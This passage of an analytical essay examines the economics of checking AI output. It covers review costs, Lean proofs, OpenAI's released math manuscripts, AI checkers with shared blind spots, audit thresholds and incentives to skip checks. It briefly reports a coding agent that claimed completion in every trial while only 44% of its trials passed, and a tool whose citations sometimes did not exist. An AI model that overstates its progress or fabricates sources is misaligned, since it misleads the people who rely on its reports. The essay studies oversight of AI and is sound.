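When an AI states its confidence, reviewers can check only the answers it is unsure of, which lowers the variable cost but not the fixed cost. If *F* is 20 minutes and *v* is 2 minutes per piece, reviewing 49% of the pieces cuts the average checking time from 22 minutes to 21 for one piece, from 40 to 30 for ten, and from 220 to 118 for a hundred (the author's figures). The saving is therefore largest in large bundles. The actual saving may be smaller, because Ahuja measured the share of output reviewed, not the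 time spent, and the answers an AI is unsure of are probably slower to check.

Citations shorten the search for each error, as long as they are real. In Ahuja's tests, about 7% of the passages the tool cited were not in the document. A program can catch these by searching the document for the quoted words, but it can't determine whether a real passage supports the claim.

### Tests and proofs

A test, written once, replaces some of the reading on each piece. If it takes *T* minutes to write and saves *u* minutes per piece, it makes up for the writing time after *T*/*u* pieces. For example, a test that takes two hours to write and cuts *v* from 2 minutes to half a minute would do so after 80 pieces. Those pieces can be spread over any number of bundles, whereas *F* recurs with each bundle.

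Relying on the AI's own report that it has finished is a poor alternative to checking the work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of how organizations run such agents, cites an evaluation of four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial, but only 44% of its trials passed an external test.

After a test passes, someone still has to judge whether it covers what the user wanted. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, lists "whether code passes a specific test" among the things that take little effort to verify, and whether it fulfils a specification among those that take a lot. Catalini, Hui and Wu make a similar distinction in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. Once a machine can measure a check, they count it as part of execution, and they reserve "verification" for the judgment that remains.

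Formal proofs are a clear example of this remainder. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, so a person never has to read the steps, however long the proof is. But a person must still read the theorem's statement and definitions to confirm that Lean checked what the mathematician meant to prove, and this is a fixed cost of each theorem. Suppose a theorem claims something about every network with a certain property, but a slip in the formal definition means that no network has it. Lean still accepts the theorem, which is true only because it applies to nothing.

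On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, sorted into 372 families that each have a main result and sometimes its consequences or alternative proofs. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to an internal model, and most results took about three hours of computing each on average. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

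Each family is a natural bundle because its manuscripts share a context. But the families contain only about two manuscripts each, so checking by family removes at most about half of the fixed cost. If comparing one main result's formal statement with the intended one took an hour, the results with Lean versions would take about 156 hours, and all 372 would take more than nine working weeks. These are the author's figures and assume one main result per family. The results without Lean versions would take far longer to check, because somebody has to follow the argument. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts usually take months or years to review a major result.

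Errors appeared within a day. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one proof, which left 719, and revised 14 others. A formal check would catch a sign error but, as Techno-Science points out, would not show whether a result is new or matters to anyone.

### Checkers with less skill than the work requires

Checks also get cheaper if someone with a lower wage can do them. Demirer and colleagues suggest that as AI improves, a firm might automate many steps and hire a single worker, possibly a less skilled one, to verify the result. This works if it's easy to see whether the result is correct. For example, someone who couldn't write a scheduling program can still confirm that no two meetings overlap.

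Catalini and colleagues expect the opposite for harder work. In their model, the cost of checking a task is

wage × feedback delay / experience.

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether a piece of work is good, which is milliseconds for a program that won't compile and years for an investment. Experience shortens the delay, because an expert can often predict the outcome, but experts are also paid more. If an expert checks a piece in 10 minutes at $180 an hour and a junior takes 20 minutes at $60, the expert costs $30 and the junior $20 (the author's figures). The junior is the better choice unless the extra errors the junior misses cost more than $10 per piece.

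Counting the feedback delay as a cost is unusual, since nobody works during most of it. Catalini and colleagues justify it by saying that whoever approves the work remains answerable until the outcome is known. The formula is an assumption, and they offer no measurements to support it, but it explains why a short review of a business strategy can be expensive, since the client pays mostly for someone to take responsibility.

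### Can AI do the checking?

Handing the check itself to AI would save the most, but Catalini and colleagues think this mostly creates false confidence. They argue that the cost of producing work falls as computing power grows, while human checking depends on hours and experience that nobody can add quickly. Automation may even reduce the supply of checkers, because junior staff learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that AI now takes over. If firms use AI checkers instead, these may have the same blind spots as the AI that did the work, in which case more pieces pass the check and more errors go undetected.

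The table applies Lijo's formula for the best checking time to this problem, using the earlier values (errors in 5% of drafts, 5 minutes on average to find one, 590 minutes of damage if one escapes). The AI checker catches 80% of the errors it can see. The figures are the author's own and leave out repairs and the cost of the AI.

| AI checker | Errors left for the person | Minutes of human checking | Errors escaped | Minutes per draft, with damage |
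|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 8.9 | 0.85% | 13.9 |
| Able to see every kind of error | 1% | 0.8 | 0.85% | 5.8 |
| Blind to half of the errors, and the person knows | 3% | 6.3 | 0.85% | 11.3 |
| Blind to half of the errors, and the person doesn't know | 3% | 0.8 | 2.5% | 15.8 |

A checker that misses many errors still saves time if the person using it allows for those misses. If they assume it catches every error, it is worse than having no checker.

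Cunningham is more hopeful. He predicts that people will attach checklists to their documents, showing that several AI models have confirmed, for example, that the facts are accurate and the argument is consistent. Programmers already work this way with tests, and mathematicians with Lean, and he expects the practice to spread to tax returns, legal memos and insurance claims. He advises asking AI for both an answer and a way to verify it. Breaking one large judgment into many small ones makes each easier to check.

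Cunningham also suggests that AI may be better at refereeing than at writing. If so, easy verification would make easy generation more valuable. He gives a simple search model in which someone has many ideas and must spend resources to learn what each is worth. In this model, extra ideas and easier testing each add little without the other. He calls his models hasty, and he supports his forecast with examples but no data.

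The two sides agree on more than it seems. Catalini and colleagues accept that some AI output, such as a mathematical proof, is much easier to check than to produce. Cunningham accepts that verification stays expensive when the answer has to be found by observing the world, such as whether a medical treatment works. They disagree about how much ordinary professional work can be turned into a list of questions that AI answers reliably, and about whether AI checkers fail on the same pieces of work as the AI that produced them.

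The evidence so far is mixed. In *GDPval*, an AI grader agreed with human experts on 66% of comparisons, nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another. This favors Cunningham, although the grader and the experts could agree and both be wrong. Zhang and colleagues also found that separate AI critics improved the work of coding agents. But in Ahuja's study, a second reading by the same AI did not improve accuracy. Accuracy rose in 4 comparisons and fell in 11, a difference that chance could explain.

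Ahuja also describes a small case of shared error. One answer key wrongly classed a client as large enough to meet the legal thresholds. Two AI models lost marks for giving the correct answer, while a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. Every automated safeguard passed, and Ahuja found the error only because a result looked implausible.

An AI check also takes money and time. In one of Lijo's experiments, a cheaper model drafted briefs and a stronger one reviewed them. This cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having the stronger model write the briefs alone. Neither approach let an error through, because the cheaper model had made none.

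A better test of shared blind spots would have several checkers separately examine the same work, which would contain known errors. If two checkers each miss 10% of the errors and their misses are independent, about 1% of the errors should get past both. If 8% get past both, the second checker adds very little. The checkers should include human experts and models from different companies, and the errors should be ones that AI made rather than planted ones.

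Researchers could also track how many minutes people spend on each accepted piece as AI improves, while auditors independently measure how many errors reviewers miss. Cunningham's view implies that the minutes will fall without more errors being missed. If the minutes stay level, or fall only because reviewers miss more errors, Catalini and colleagues are closer to the truth. For work whose results take years to appear, researchers could keep the AI's checklists and later compare them with what happened.

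### When to stop checking

The only way to remove the floor is to skip the check. In Lijo's model, skipping it makes sense once the error rate is below κ/*L*, the average time needed to find an error divided by the damage the error would do. With the earlier values, that threshold is 0.85%.

This calculation has no fixed cost. If each check also has one, skipping it saves more, so the threshold is higher. Let *x* be the ratio *pL*/κ, which is the error rate measured in multiples of Lijo's threshold. Not checking costs κ*x* minutes per piece on average. Checking for the best length of time costs *F*/*n* + κ ln *x* + κ, including the damage from errors that still escape. The two are equal when

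κ(*x* − 1 − ln *x*) = *F*/*n*.

The table gives the solutions for *F* = 20 minutes. The last column applies the method that Lijo uses to work out how many audits in a row must find no error before one can say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below the threshold. (The extension to fixed costs is the author's own.)

| Pieces sharing the check | Error rate below which checking doesn't pay | Clean audits needed |
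|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 50 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 123 |
| 10 | 1.8% | 161 |
| 20 | 1.5% | 198 |
| Very many | 0.85% | 352 |

Bundling therefore widens the range of work that is worth checking. At an error rate of 3%, it makes sense to use a single piece unchecked but to check ten such pieces together.

The fixed cost also makes the best checking time jump when the error rate passes the threshold, where it would otherwise grow gradually from zero. With a 20-minute fixed cost and one piece, it jumps to almost ten minutes, because a brief check wouldn't justify the preparation.

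Showing that an AI is good enough to go unchecked takes many audits. An AI with a true error rate of 0.4%, less than half the threshold in the last row, would have only about a one-in-four chance of getting through 352 audits without an error. It would need a rate below about 0.2% to pass more often than it failed. The audits also have to cover the same AI and the same kind of work, so the count starts again with a new model or a new kind of client. People who already check the AI's work can collect this evidence with little extra effort by recording what they find.

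Far fewer clean audits are needed to justify skipping a check when errors do less damage or the check costs more. In Lijo's experiment, checking was worthwhile only above an error rate of 4.5%, which about 67 clean audits could rule out. The cheaper model's 140 error-free briefs were enough to justify skipping the review, but only because someone had audited them.

### Workers who delegate too much

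A firm may want a check that its workers have no reason to carry out. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to do a task by hand or give it to AI, and how much effort to put into checking its output. Workers differ in how efficiently they do the task and how well they spot AI's errors. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand.

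The worker then chooses among manual work, unchecked delegation and checked delegation. Mixing manual work and delegation is never better than the best of these three, so a slight difference in ability can move a worker from doing everything by hand to delegating everything. The change from unchecked to checked delegation is smoother, because the model has no fixed verification cost and verification effort can increase gradually from zero. Adding a fixed cost would make this change abrupt too, for the reason given above.

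Under the paper's default values, a small change can matter a good deal. The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer, so delegating without checking loses the worker 1.4 units on average. If doing the task by hand takes slightly more than 1.4 units of effort, a worker who is bad at spotting errors will delegate and not check. At that point, by the paper's calculation, the employer's benefit drops from 7.1 units to 4.9, while the worker's hardly changes.

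Better AI can make this worse. In another example, the worker is poor at spotting errors, and doing the task by hand takes 1 unit of effort. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, the worker does the task by hand and the employer gets 7.2 units. When the AI improves to 70%, the worker is better off delegating, and the employer's benefit falls to 6.2. This happens because the worker avoids the effort but bears only part of the loss from failure, not because anyone in the model misjudges the AI. Workers who are good at finding errors, however, become more valuable to the employer as the AI improves.

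Huang and colleagues use one radiologist's records to show how to fit their model to data. Working alone, the radiologist matched the expert diagnosis in 44.7% of 38 cases. With AI's help, the radiologist matched it in 39.5% and took about a third less time per case. The AI alone matched it in 36.8%. This fits the pattern, but the drop in the radiologist's accuracy is two cases, and Huang and colleagues don't claim that the result validates their model.

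One proposed remedy is to pay workers for checks the employer can observe. In the model, this makes checked delegation more common and quality losses rarer. The payment would have to reward real scrutiny, because a worker can leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it.

### Who pays for a skipped check

Firms have the same reason to skip checks as their workers. Suppose a firm bears only a tenth of the damage from its errors and its customers bear the rest. With Lijo's values, it will stop checking when the error rate is below 8.5%, instead of 0.85%. The table shows the result for an AI that gets 5% of drafts wrong (in minutes per draft; author's calculation).

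| | Cost to the firm | Cost to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm checks for 8.9 minutes | 9.4 | 4.5 | 13.9 |
| The firm doesn't check | 3.0 | 26.6 | 29.5 |

By skipping the check, the firm saves about 6 minutes per draft and costs other people 22.

Catalini and colleagues consider this the central market failure of an economy in which AI does most of the work. Checking also produces tools, precedents and knowledge about how AI fails. Other firms can use these for free, which gives each firm another reason to check too little. If buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, careful firms can't charge more for checking, and cheaper unchecked work drives theirs out of the market.

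Catalini and colleagues propose making firms pay for the damage, through strict liability or compulsory insurance. Firms would then spend more on checks, and might sell a guaranteed result instead of software. The guarantee would help customers who can't judge the work, but only firms with enough capital could offer it, so Catalini and colleagues expect a few large firms to dominate. Liability also works poorly when the damage appears years later or is spread thinly over many people, and they expect firms to check least in these cases.

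The same question arises with the mathematics manuscripts, although they have no customer. OpenAI chose which results to publish, and mathematicians have to do much of the work of establishing whether they are right, new and important. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports the recommendations of an independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted. The group wants AI companies to supply formal proofs where possible, fund researchers' efforts to understand the results, and stop testing advanced problems on models that mathematicians can't use. OpenAI has promised money for workshops and conferences, which would shift part of the cost back to the company.
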